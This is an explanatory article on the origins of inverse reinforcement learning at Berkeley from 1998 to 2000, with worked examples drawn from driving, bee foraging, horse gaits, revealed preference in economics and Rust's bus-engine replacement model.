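# The origins of inverse reinforcement learning at Berkeley, 1998 to 2000

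## What does it mean to recover a reward function from behaviour?

A driver takes the coast road home every evening, despite knowing that the motorway is faster. A colleague who has watched this for a few weeks will conclude that the driver wants something besides getting home, perhaps the view or a quiet half hour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) formalises this inference. Given a description of an environment and a record of what an agent does in it, the task is to find the reward function that the agent is maximising.

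In machine learning, a reward is a number attached to each situation an agent can be in, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible over time. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Ng and Russell (2000) published the first algorithms under the name "inverse reinforcement learning" in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to teach machines skills from an expert's example and to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. The definition has hardly changed since. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) still describe the aim as explaining observed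 behaviour by uncovering an underlying reward, and they note that later versions of the idea have influenced robotics and economists' studies of choice over time.

### The model of an agent and its environment

Ng and Russell stated the problem for a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) described its parts in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field. An MDP has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. Transition probabilities $P_{sa}(s')$ give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $R$ assigns numerical rewards, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

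We can model the driver's evening with five states: a junction, two consecutive stretches of coast road, one stretch of motorway, and home. The driver's only choice is which road to take at the junction. Every move is certain, so each transition probability is 0 or 1, and home leads back to itself forever. The driver earns a reward of 1 for each step at home, 0 at the junction and on the motorway, and some number $c$ on each stretch of coast road.

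A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "always take the coast road at the junction". Kaelbling and colleagues rely on a 1957 result by the mathematician Richard Bellman, who showed that a discounted problem of this kind has an optimal policy that always picks the same action in a given state. An observer can therefore treat a steady habit as a candidate for the best possible behaviour, without looking for a plan that changes over time.

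From a starting state $s_0$, a policy leads through states $s_1, s_2$ and so on, and the quantity to maximise is the expected discounted total

$$E\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots\right].$$

Kaelbling and colleagues interpret the discount factor $\gamma$ as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick that keeps the infinite sum finite. In their example, an agent chooses once among three paths. The first gives a reward of 2 per step after a short wait, the second gives 10 per step after a longer wait, and the third gives 11 per step after a slightly longer wait still. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the paths are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the first is best. An observer who sees an agent choose the first path might think it dislikes large rewards, when it only discounts delayed rewards heavily.

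Two functions do most of the work in what follows. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted total from state $s$ onwards when the agent follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total when the agent first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and follows $\pi$ from then on. The Bellman equations tie them together:

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{s\pi(s)}(s')\, V^\pi(s')$$

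$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{sa}(s')\, V^\pi(s')$$

The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted average value of the next state. The two lines differ only in the action that determines the next state, which is the policy's own action in the upper line and an arbitrary $a$ in the lower. For a fixed policy, the upper line gives one linear equation per state, and solving these equations simultaneously gives all the values.

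For the driver's case, we can use $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, so that the coast road is as pleasant as being at home.

- Home is worth $1 + 0.9V$, where $V$ is its own value, so it is worth 10.
- The motorway is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$.
- The second stretch of coast road is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, and so by the same sum is the first.
- At the junction, then, the Q-value of turning towards the coast is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, against $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ for the motorway.

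The coast road is the better choice. If $c$ drops to 0.2, the road's Q-value falls to about 7.6, so a driver with those tastes should take the motorway.

A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its action has the highest Q-value:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_{a} Q^\pi(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

A policy is optimal if, in every state, taking a different first action and then following the policy gives no improvement. For an MDP with ten states and four actions, this can be checked with forty Q-values, without comparing the policy to all $4^{10}$ (just over a million) possible policies. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an algorithm, policy iteration, that uses this condition to find good policies by switching to better actions until no switch helps. In the inverse problem, the same condition turns "this behaviour is optimal" into a list of inequalities that the unknown reward has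 to satisfy.

Kaelbling and colleagues attach rewards to pairs of state and action, whereas the equations above attach them to states alone, as Ng and Russell's do. With rewards on states, $R(s)$ is the same in every Q-value for a given state, so it cancels when one compares actions, leaving only the expected value of where each action leads. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lay out the proof of Ng and Russell's theorem, in which this cancellation is an early step. A reward on states alone cannot penalise an action directly. If the driver avoids the motorway because merging is stressful, the model has to assign the stress to the state of being on the motorway.

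### The forward problem and the inverse problem

In the forward problem, the reward function is given and the task is to find the policy. If the transition probabilities are also known, this is a planning problem that one can solve by computation alone, as with the driver. Reinforcement learning in the usual sense is harder, because the agent starts without the transition probabilities and has to learn by acting. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary exchange between an agent and its environment. The agent takes action 2 in state 65, receives a reward of 7 and moves to state 15. There it takes action 1, receives a reward of -4 and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time receives 5 and moves to state 44.

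Without the rewards of 7, −4 and 5, that exchange is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The observer in the inverse problem has this kind of data and wants to recover the missing rewards. Unlike the learning agent, the observer also knows the transition probabilities and assumes that the behaviour is already optimal. The name "inverse reinforcement learning" is therefore slightly misleading. Because the dynamics are known and there is no trial and error, the problem posed in 2000 is closer to the inverse of planning than of learning.

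| Problem | Known | Sought |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | States, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor, reward function | An optimal policy |
| Reinforcement learning | States, actions, discount factor, and the rewards and next states met while acting | An optimal policy |
| IRL from a policy | States, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor, the whole policy | A reward function |
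| IRL from trajectories | As above, but with a finite set of trajectories in place of the policy | A reward function |

McGill University (2024) course slides make the same distinction between the last two rows, starting with a known policy and then moving to the more general case of execution traces. A known policy gives more information because it includes what the agent would do in every state, even those it never enters. The driver's trajectories don't show what the driver would do on the motorway, since the driver is never on it. Ng and Russell derived two algorithms for a fully known policy and a third for trajectories, which they described as the more realistic case.

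In the driving example, the observer must know the transition probabilities to infer what the driver wants. If roadworks have made the motorway the slower route, taking the coast road is no evidence that the driver likes the sea. The observer must also know what the driver believes. If the driver wrongly expects a traffic jam on the motorway every evening, an observer who knows the road is clear will conclude that the driver prefers the coast.

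Now run the example backwards. The observer sees the coast road chosen every evening, knows the roads, takes $\gamma$ to be 0.9, and fixes the reward at 1 for home and 0 for the motorway and the junction. Which values of $c$ make the choice optimal? The first stretch of coast road is worth $1.9c + 8.1$ and the motorway is worth 9, so $c$ has to be at least about 0.47. For a general discount factor the bound works out to

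$$c \ge \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

If the observer had assumed that $\gamma$ was 0.5, any $c$ of at least one third would have fit the behaviour. The inference therefore gives a range of values for $c$, and that range depends on how patient the observer assumes the agent to be. The observer also had to fix the other rewards by hand before inferring the range. Ng and Russell called the existence of many rewards that fit the same optimal policy *degeneracy*, and they described it as a key issue in every version of the problem they treated.

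Later definitions are slightly less strict. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a literature review, starts with a set of demonstrations and an MDP without its reward function, and defines the task as finding the reward that "best describes" the demonstrations. This wording allows for demonstrations that are not exactly optimal under any reward in the candidate set.

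Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) present copying behaviour as the simple alternative to recovering a reward function. They describe its weakness as a lack of robustness, because the imitator has seen few situations and has no guidance when conditions change. If a landslide closes the coast road, a rule copied from the driver is useless, while a reward function still ranks the remaining routes. The slides also use cycling to show why it can be hard to write the reward down directly, since people can demonstrate how to ride a bicycle far more easily than they can state what they are optimising.

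### Three papers, 1998 to 2000

Russell's abstract appeared on 24 July 1998, on pages 101 to 103 of the proceedings of the eleventh annual Conference on Computational Learning Theory (COLT), a meeting on the mathematical theory of learning. Its title does not mention inverse reinforcement learning. Russell was already an established researcher. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Stuart Russell OBE FRS*, he had studied physics at Oxford and computer science at Stanford and joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986. He had shared the Computers and Thought Award in 1995. He had also worked on the forward problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell built prior knowledge into reinforcement learning by restricting the policies a learner may consider.

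In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (ICML 1999), Ng, Harada and Russell asked which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy unchanged. Engineers often add extra rewards to speed up an agent's training, a practice known as reward shaping, and some of these additions had produced well-known bugs in what the agents learned. Ng, Harada and Russell identified a family of additions that never change the optimal policy. The result bears directly on IRL because an observer of optimal behaviour cannot distinguish between two rewards that lead to the same optimal policies.

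Ng and Russell presented the IRL paper at ICML 2000, held at Stanford University. They characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, derived the three algorithms, and tried them on simple problems with finite or continuous state spaces. To choose among the many rewards that fit, they looked for one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse policies. This gave them a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

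Andrew Ng was a doctoral student at Berkeley in his early twenties when both ICML papers came out. His supervisor was Michael I. Jordan, not Russell. His 2003 thesis was titled *Shaping and Policy Search in Reinforcement Learning*, which recalls the 1999 paper but does not refer to the inverse problem.

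## What did Stuart Russell ask in 1998, and why did he look to animals?

Russell's 1998 abstract states the problem so briefly that later authors tend to copy it out almost word for word. Ng and Russell did so in 2000, and so does the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*. An observer starts from

1. measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, "in a variety of circumstances",
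2. measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, "if needed",
3. a model of the environment, "if available",

and has to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. The statement has no equations, and it is broader than the problem Ng and Russell went on to solve. It does not require an MDP, known dynamics, or an agent that can see which state it is in.

### Why the statement asks for these things

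A single habit is consistent with many rewards, so the circumstances have to vary to narrow them down. If the driver from the previous section takes the coast road every evening, the reward $c$ for each stretch of it must be at least 0.47, but it could also be 5 or 500. Suppose a diversion then adds a third stretch to the coast road for a week, and the driver switches to the motorway. With a discount factor of 0.9, the longer coast road is worth $2.71c + 7.29$ from its first stretch, and the motorway is still worth 9. Together, the two choices put $c$ between about 0.47 and 0.63.

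The model of the environment specifies what each action leads to. Russell's "if available" allows for an observer who has to learn the dynamics from the same data. In a laboratory, the experimenter often has the model already, having built the environment, and knows, for instance, how much nectar is in each artificial flower. An observer watching bees in a meadow has to find that out.

Sensory inputs matter when the agent knows less than the observer. Suppose a third of the yellow flowers in an experiment hold nectar and the rest are empty, and the bees can see a flower's colour but not what is inside. An observer who knows which flowers are empty, and assumes the bees know too, will see them repeatedly land on empty flowers and conclude that they like empty flowers. If the agent can see the whole state, the record of states already contains everything it senses and the second item adds nothing,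 which is why that item is listed as "if needed".

In the last part of the statement, Russell takes for granted that the agent *is optimising* some reward. Bumblebees are an awkward case for this assumption. Keasar and colleagues (2002) compare a foraging bee to a gambler with several slot machines, whose best strategy is to find the machine with the highest expected return and stay with it. Bumblebees do not maximise expected reward in this way. After a learning period, they make most but not all of their visits to one rewarding species. An observer can call this a failure to optimise, or can add something to the reward, such as a benefit from knowing which other flowers have come into bloom. Russell's wording favours the second reading.

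### An abstract about uncertainty

Nine of the 23 references in the 1998 abstract, the largest group, concern another problem, the uncertainty in its title, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. They are about agents that cannot see the full state of their environment, or about the probabilistic networks that researchers use to keep track of hidden quantities. Russell co-wrote five of the nine. Another six references concern animal behaviour or machines modelled on it, and two are by economists who had been estimating people's preferences from their choices.

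In an earlier invited abstract, *Uncertain Learning Agents*, Russell described this research programme without mentioning the inference of rewards. He argued that AI had only recently begun to take partial observability seriously, even though it may be the main reason intelligent agents need memory and internal representations. He promised methods for learning models of partially observable environments and using them to track what is happening, along with reinforcement learning that exploits hierarchical descriptions of behaviour.

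An agent that cannot see the state can act on a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Write $b(s)$ for the belief, $a$ for the action taken and $O(o \mid s')$ for the chance of observing $o$ in state $s'$. The updated belief is

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P_{sa}(s')\, b(s).$$

The sum predicts where the action has probably led, and the factor in front reweights each possibility by how well it explains the new observation. Suppose there is a jam on the motorway one evening in five, and the car radio warns of a jam on 90% of evenings with one and 10% of evenings without. After a warning, the driver's probability of a jam rises from 20% to about 69%. Without a warning, it falls to about 3%.

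A driver might take the coast road after every traffic warning on the radio and the motorway otherwise. To an observer who has recorded only the routes, the driver looks indecisive. An observer who has also recorded the broadcasts can see the pattern and start to ask how much the driver minds a jam. Partial observability therefore affects the inverse problem as well as the forward one, because the observer has to reconstruct what the agent believed before working out what it wanted.

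### Animals as reinforcement learners

Neuroscientists had by then started to use reinforcement learning as a theory of how animals learn. In 1995, three years before Russell's abstract, COLT itself had published a short review of this work by Sejnowski, Dayan and Montague, in *Predictive Hebbian Learning*. In their account, an animal uses the stimuli it perceives to predict $V(t)$, the discounted sum of its rewards from time $t$ onwards. If the predictions are right, they satisfy $V(t) = r(t) + \gamma V(t+1)$, which is the Bellman equation of the previous section with time steps in place of states. The animal can learn by reducing the amount by which this equation fails, the temporal-difference error:

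$$\epsilon(t) = r(t) + \gamma V(t+1) - V(t).$$

Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a monkey gets a sip of juice. At first the monkey doesn't expect the juice, so the juice produces a positive error. After many repetitions the monkey expects juice when it sees the light, and the juice no longer produces an error. The light now does, because the monkey can't predict when it will come on. Sejnowski and colleagues suggested that neurons in the midbrain's ventral tegmental area that release the chemical messenger dopamine signal this temporal-difference error. In recordings from untrained animals, many of these neurons fire when the reward arrives. After training, few respond to the reward and more respond to the cue.

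In this theory, the reward $r(t)$ is a number that the animal receives. Sejnowski and colleagues end by listing open questions about how the brain represents stimuli, how it represents time, and how it rejects coincidences that are not causes, but they do not ask what determines the reward. This omission is reasonable for a thirsty monkey and a sip of juice, because the experimenter chose the juice knowing that the monkey would want it.

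Russell also cited Doya and Sejnowski's 1995 model of how young birds learn to sing. The simulated bird varies its song and keeps the changes that bring it closer to a tutor's song it has memorised. Here too, the modellers chose the reward (the similarity between the two songs) and then studied how a bird might learn to increase it.

In their 2000 paper, Ng and Russell gave the modelling of animal and human learning as the first motive for IRL. They accepted the behavioural and neurological evidence that animals learn by reinforcement, but objected that models in this literature take the reward as fixed and known. They argued that a scientist studying an animal should treat the reward function as unknown and investigate it empirically, and they used the bee as their example.

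### The bee model and the reward it assumed

Leslie Real and colleagues had let bumblebees forage on artificial flowers of two colours. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of nectar. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest held none, so the average was the same for both colours. The bees made 85% of their visits to the blue flowers. When Real's group swapped the colours, the bees changed their preference within one to three visits. The bees visited both colours equally when the researchers made the average yield of the variable flowers high enough.

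The model that Russell cited appeared in *Nature* in 1995 and placed a simulated bee in a three-dimensional field of flowers. *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*, an earlier conference paper by Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, describes the core of the model in a simpler setting. The three researchers based the model on a real neuron, VUMmx1, which sends connections throughout the bee's brain and fires in response to sugar. In conditioning experiments, the neuron's firing can take the place of the sugar.

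The model bee has two numbers in its head, $w_B$ and $w_Y$, which are its predictions of the reward from a blue and from a yellow flower. After landing on a flower and receiving reward $r$, it compares $r$ with its prediction for that colour and moves the prediction part of the way:

$$w \leftarrow w + \lambda\,(r - w).$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$ the new prediction is almost entirely the last reward. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it is an average over many visits. The model bee then chooses its next flower at random, with odds that favour the higher prediction:

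$$q(Y) = \frac{e^{\mu w_Y}}{e^{\mu w_B} + e^{\mu w_Y}}.$$

Here $q(Y)$ is the probability of choosing yellow. A larger $\mu$ makes the bee more likely to pick whichever colour has the higher prediction. Montague and colleagues got similar results with values of $\mu$ from 2.8 to 6.0.

Finally, they had to decide how much reward a given amount of nectar produces. They assumed a saturating function, which rises steeply over the first few microlitres and then flattens. Lawrence Harder and Real had suggested such a curve and justified it on biomechanical grounds. This curve favours the constant flowers, because the 6 microlitres in a full yellow flower are worth less than three times the 2 microlitres in a blue one. If $v$ microlitres gave a reward of $v/(v+2)$, for example, a blue flower would be worth 0.5, and a yellow one would be worth 0.75 a third of the time, or 0.25 on average.

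With $\lambda = 0.9$, the model bee made 83% of its visits to the blue flowers, against 85% for the real bees. After the swap, the model made 20% of its visits to blue and the real bees made 23%. The model also reproduced the trade-off between average yield and variability at which real bees became indifferent between the colours. Again, $\lambda = 0.9$ fitted better than 0.1. Montague and colleagues concluded that bees use information from only a short stretch of recent visits.

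This is a good fit, but it is weak evidence for the saturating reward, because a bee whose reward is proportional to nectar can also favour blue flowers. Suppose the reward is 0.5 for a blue flower, 1.5 for a full yellow one and 0 for an empty one, so that the two colours are worth the same on average. Suppose also that the bee predicts each colour will give what it gave last time, which is the limit of fast learning, and that $\mu = 4$. After an empty yellow flower, the bee chooses yellow only 12% of the time, and it takes about 25 visits on average to find a full yellow one and prefer yellow again. After a full yellow flower, it chooses yellow 98% of the time, but it finds an empty one after about one and a half visits on average. In the long run, this bee makes 83% of its visits to blue flowers.

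So a fast learner that values every drop of nectar equally avoids the variable flowers about as strongly as the real bees did. A slow learner with the saturating reward above and $\mu = 6$ comes out at 82%. Real bees switched colours quickly, which is evidence against the slow learner but not against the proportional reward. From the 85% figure alone, an observer cannot tell whether bees find a sixth microlitre less rewarding than the first or just remember the last disappointing flower. Harder and Real's biomechanical argument helps here because it does not depend on the choice data.

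### Nectar, flight time, wind and predators

In the flower experiment, the two colours differed only in nectar. Ng and Russell pointed out that a bee might weigh nectar against flight distance, time, and the risk from wind and predators. They found it hard to see how anyone could work out the relative weights of these attributes in advance.

With a single attribute and no uncertainty, a modeller can get away with a rough guess. If all flowers are equally near and equally safe, any reward that increases with nectar ranks them in the same order, and the bee should go to the fullest one. Adding a second attribute breaks this. Take a reward of the form

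$$R = w_1 \cdot \text{nectar} - w_2 \cdot \text{flight time} - w_3 \cdot \text{danger}.$$

A bee with a small $w_2$ prefers a distant flower with 6 microlitres of nectar to a near one with 2, while a bee with a large $w_2$ prefers the near one. Both bees like nectar and dislike long flights, so the signs of the weights are not enough to predict which flower a bee will choose. The modeller also needs the ratios between the weights, and each new attribute adds another ratio.

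Russell's references include *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa about this problem in human decision-making. An analyst helping a government choose an airport site can ask officials how many extra minutes of travel they would accept for a given reduction in noise. Researchers can't question a bee, and its choices are the main evidence about its weights, so a method for inferring weights from choices is useful.

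Evolutionary theory narrows the candidates for the weights. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, so the weights should reflect how much each microlitre of nectar and each brush with a spider changes a bee's contribution to the colony. But those effects on reproduction also have to be measured, which is probably harder than measuring the weights themselves. The horse studies show how a plausible argument from economy can become doubtful once somebody measures a second attribute.

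### Why does a horse start to gallop?

As a horse speeds up, it changes from a walk to a trot and then to a gallop. Ponies start to trot at around 2 metres per second and to gallop at 4 to 5. Russell's references include two papers on these changes, one proposing that they save energy and a later one disputing it. The reference list doesn't show how Russell used the papers, but they are a clear example of scientists proposing a reward for an animal and then testing it.

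Donald Hoyt and C. Richard Taylor published the first in 1981. They measured how fast ponies used energy at different speeds in each gait, including speeds at which the ponies would normally have switched to another. Energy use rose with speed in every gait, and the ponies changed gait at about the speed where the other gait began to use less energy. Describing the work in 1985, Taylor added that horses moving freely over the ground also pick the speed within each gait that uses the least energy per unit of distance, and that this minimum is the same for walking, trotting and galloping. In IRL terms, the hypothesis is that a horse's reward for each stretch of ground is minus the energy it spends there.

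Ten years later Claire Farley and Taylor reported a different result in *A mechanical trigger for the trot-gallop transition in horses* (1991). They raised the speed of a treadmill by 0.33 metres per second every minute until a pony changed gait, then held the speed for a minute to see whether it kept galloping. The ponies switched to a gallop at a speed where galloping used more energy than trotting. Galloping did reduce the peak force on their muscles, tendons and bones, and presumably the risk of injury. When the ponies carried weights, they switched at a lower speed but at the same critical level of force.

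The load shows why Russell asked for behavior in varied circumstances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pony is about to switch to a gallop at a speed where galloping takes 4% more energy and lowers the peak force by 16%. If its reward is a weighted sum of energy use and peak force, the pony is indifferent when $4w_E = 16w_F$, so a percentage point of energy must matter to it four times as much as a percentage point of force. Any switching speed at which galloping takes more energy and reduces force yields some such ratio, so one observation can't refute the weighted sum. A load changes both quantities, but the same ratio must predict the new switching speed. A constant critical force looks more like a ceiling that the pony won't exceed than like a fixed trade-off between energy and force.

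The fall in switching speed is weaker evidence on its own than the constant force, because a load slows horses down even when they aren't about to change gait. In a 2001 study, the preferred trotting speed of seven horses fell from 3.33 to 3.13 metres per second when they carried 19% of their body weight, according to the abstract reproduced by Mad Barn, a horse feed company.

Wickler and colleagues (2003), in *The energetics of the trot–gallop transition*, returned to the question with seven larger horses, which averaged 467 kilograms against 140 for Farley and Taylor's ponies. They criticised Hoyt and Taylor for not determining the switching speeds rigorously. They changed the treadmill speed in steps of 0.25 metres per second, held each speed for a minute and recorded the gait. Each horse went back and forth between trotting and galloping over a range of speeds, rather than switching at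 a single speed.

To find out what each gait cost, they trained five of the horses to trot at speeds where they would normally gallop and to gallop where they would normally trot, and measured oxygen consumption in both gaits. They did this on the level and on a 10% slope. The average speeds, in metres per second, were:

| | Level | 10% slope |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest speed at which the horse kept trotting for a minute | 5.09 | 4.44 |
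| Speed at which trotting and galloping cost the same | 5.11 | 4.43 |
| Slowest speed at which the horse kept galloping for a minute | 5.71 | 4.98 |

The horses stopped trotting steadily at almost exactly the speed where trotting stopped using less energy than galloping. By the time they galloped steadily, which is how Farley and Taylor had defined the switch, galloping used less energy. Farley and Taylor had found the opposite. Wickler and colleagues called the discrepancy puzzling. They noted differences in breed, body mass and how the treadmill sped up, but doubted that the differences in method could explain it.

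Wickler and colleagues also had reason to think that trotting uphill does not raise the peak forces, yet the horses switched gaits at speeds about 13% lower on the slope. The speed at which the two gaits use equal energy fell as well, which favours energy over force as the explanation. The assumption about forces is the weakest part of this argument, because there is some evidence that a slope shifts load from the front legs to the hind legs. Wickler and colleagues conceded that the front legs could set the limit on level ground and the hind legs on a slope.

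Neither hypothesis explains why the horses switch back and forth between trotting and galloping in this range of speeds. Galloping there uses less energy and produces lower forces, yet the horses still drop back into a trot. Wickler and colleagues suspected that some other signal was involved and noted that a galloping horse swings its legs forward about 10% faster. In IRL terms, no positive weights on energy and force make both the gallop and the return to a trot optimal, so either the list of attributes is incomplete or the horses are not optimising at those speeds.

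Much of the later dispute concerns what triggers the change of gait. In *Interstride variability triggers gait transitions in mammals and birds*, Granatosky and colleagues (2018) propose that the trigger is variation from one stride to the next. They note that it is unclear which sensation would tell an animal that another gait would save energy, and they quote Farley and Taylor's own doubts on the point. This objection has less force against energy as a reward than against energy as a trigger, because a reward function summarises what the behaviour achieves and does not have to correspond to anything the horse feels. A horse could start galloping when its legs hurt or its rhythm becomes uneven, and the habit could still save energy at most speeds. However, Farley and Taylor also measured that the switch raised energy use, which directly contradicts the reward hypothesis.

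Some researchers still argue that animals change gait to save energy. In *An extension to the collisional model of the energetic cost of support*, Usherwood (2019) derived a change from trot to canter at intermediate speeds from the assumption that the animal minimises mechanical work. *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions*, a robotics study that reviews the candidate explanations, reports that energy is the most widely accepted but that there is no clear consensus. Anyone inferring a horse's reward from its gaits would need to include energy, peak force and stride regularity in the list of attributes from the start, because they could not infer a weight for an attribute they had left out, however much behaviour they observed.

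## Had economists and control engineers already asked the question?

When Russell's abstract appeared, economists had spent sixty years inferring what people want from what they choose, and the control engineer Rudolf Kalman had solved a version of the problem in 1964. Russell knew of at least the economists' work. His references include a 1978 paper by Thomas Sargent and a later one by John Rust, but nothing by Kalman.

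### Revealed preference

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of demand based on purchases rather than on satisfaction, which nobody could measure. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, the shopper has revealed a preference for the first. The shopper should then never buy the second basket at prices where the first costs no more.

Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and a shopper spends $5 on one apple and two loaves. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends $5 on two apples and one loaf. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $4, leaving a dollar for something extra. If the shopper always prefers more to less, no fixed tastes can explain both purchases.

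In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out the test for any finite list of purchases. Write $p_t$ for the prices at purchase $t$ and $x_t$ for the basket. A utility function that increases with every good fits the whole list exactly when there are numbers $U_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ such that, for every pair of purchases,

$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

Here $U_t$ is the utility of basket $t$ and $\lambda_t$ is what an extra dollar was worth to the shopper at the time. The inequality limits how much better basket $s$ can be than basket $t$, given how much more it would have cost. For the shopper above, it gives $U_2 \le U_1 - \lambda_1$ and $U_1 \le U_2 - \lambda_2$. Adding these gives $0 \le -\lambda_1 - \lambda_2$, which is impossible when $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are positive.

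The test depends entirely on the assumption that more is better. Without it, a constant utility would fit every possible record, including the inconsistent one, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere explains any observed behaviour in the same way. Afriat's assumption excludes constant utilities, and everyone who works on the inverse problem has to exclude them somehow.

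Afriat's test and Ng and Russell's optimality condition are both lists of linear inequalities, and they are alike in other ways. In lecture slides from an Indian Institute of Science course on Markov decision processes (MDPs), the value of a policy is the reward of each state multiplied by the discounted number of visits the policy makes there, summed over states. A policy is then a basket of visits, and the reward function gives the value of each visit. The transition probabilities determine which baskets the agent could have had, just as prices determine which baskets a shopper could have bought. The observer of an MDP therefore needs the transition probabilities for the same reason that Samuelson needed the prices.

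### A firm that hires and fires

This week's groceries don't affect next week's prices, so Samuelson and Afriat could compare purchases without modelling how one led to the next. Hiring is harder, because a firm that takes on workers today will have to pay to lay them off if wages rise next year. Sargent dealt with this in *Estimation of Dynamic Labor Demand Schedules under Rational Expectations* (1978). In a version simplified to one kind of worker, the firm chooses its workforce $n_t$ at wage $w_t$ to maximise the expected discounted sum of

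$$f n_t - \tfrac{h}{2} n_t^2 - w_t n_t - \tfrac{\delta}{2}(n_t - n_{t-1})^2.$$

The first two terms are output, and the last is the cost of changing the size of the workforce. The economist observes wages and employment and wants $h$ and $\delta$. If a fraction $\rho$ of any wage rise survives into the next period, the best policy is a linear rule:

$$n_t = \lambda n_{t-1} - \frac{\lambda}{\delta\,(1 - \gamma\lambda\rho)}\, w_t + \text{constant},$$

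where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $h$, $\delta$ and the discount factor $\gamma$.

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the fraction is $0.8/\delta$ if wage rises vanish after one period. If nine-tenths of each rise carries over from one period to the next, the fraction is about three times as large, because the firm expects to pay the higher wage for years. An economist who overlooked this persistence would see the firm cut jobs readily and conclude that firing is cheap. Sargent therefore estimated the wage process and the hiring rule together, so that the firm's forecasts had to match how wages actually moved.

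### Harold Zurcher's buses

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided for each bus whether to replace its engine. A replacement cost $9,499 on average for the newer buses and $7,513 for those bought in 1975, but an old engine costs more to maintain and is more likely to break down with passengers on board. Rust had no figures for the cost of maintenance, breakdowns or annoyed passengers, so he inferred the combined cost from Zurcher's decisions. Operations researchers usually start from an objective and derive the best replacement strategy, and in a footnote Rust described his own study as the "inverse" problem.

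The state was the mileage since the last replacement, $x$, which Rust divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. His main estimates used 104 buses and 8,156 monthly observations. The unknowns were the cost of a replacement and a running cost $c(x)$ that changes with mileage. He set $c(0)$ to zero, because adding the same amount to the costs of keeping and replacing an engine doesn't change any decision.

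If mileage is all that matters, the best policy is to replace an engine once its mileage passes a fixed threshold. Zurcher replaced engines at anything from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles, which no single threshold can explain. The usual remedy was to add a random error to the predicted decision. Rust thought this was inconsistent, because it meant assuming that Zurcher optimises and then that he departs from the optimum at random.

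Rust put the randomness into the state instead. Each month Zurcher learns two things that the economist does not: a shock $\varepsilon_0$ to the payoff from keeping the engine and a shock $\varepsilon_1$ to the payoff from replacing it. A driver may report that the bus is running smoothly, for example, or all the service bays may be full. Let $v(x,0)$ and $v(x,1)$ be the values of keeping and replacing, including all later consequences but without this month's shocks. Zurcher picks the option with the larger $v + \varepsilon$. From his side nothing is random. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that makes the algebra easy, the economist sees him replace the engine with probability

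$$P(\text{replace} \mid x) = \frac{e^{v(x,1)}}{e^{v(x,0)} + e^{v(x,1)}}.$$

The model bee in the previous section chose between flowers by the same formula, but its choices were themselves random. Here the randomness comes from what the observer can't see.

The values satisfy a Bellman equation in which a logarithm replaces the usual maximum:

$$v(x,i) = u(x,i) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, i)\, \ln\!\left(e^{v(x',0)} + e^{v(x',1)}\right).$$

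Here $u(x,i)$ is minus the cost of option $i$ this month. Rust's fitting procedure, the nested fixed point algorithm, has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop solves this equation for all 90 mileage bands, given a guess at the costs. The outer loop computes how probable Zurcher's actual decisions are under that guess, then changes the guess to make them more probable. On an IBM PC, the inner loop took about a minute and each full evaluation took about four.

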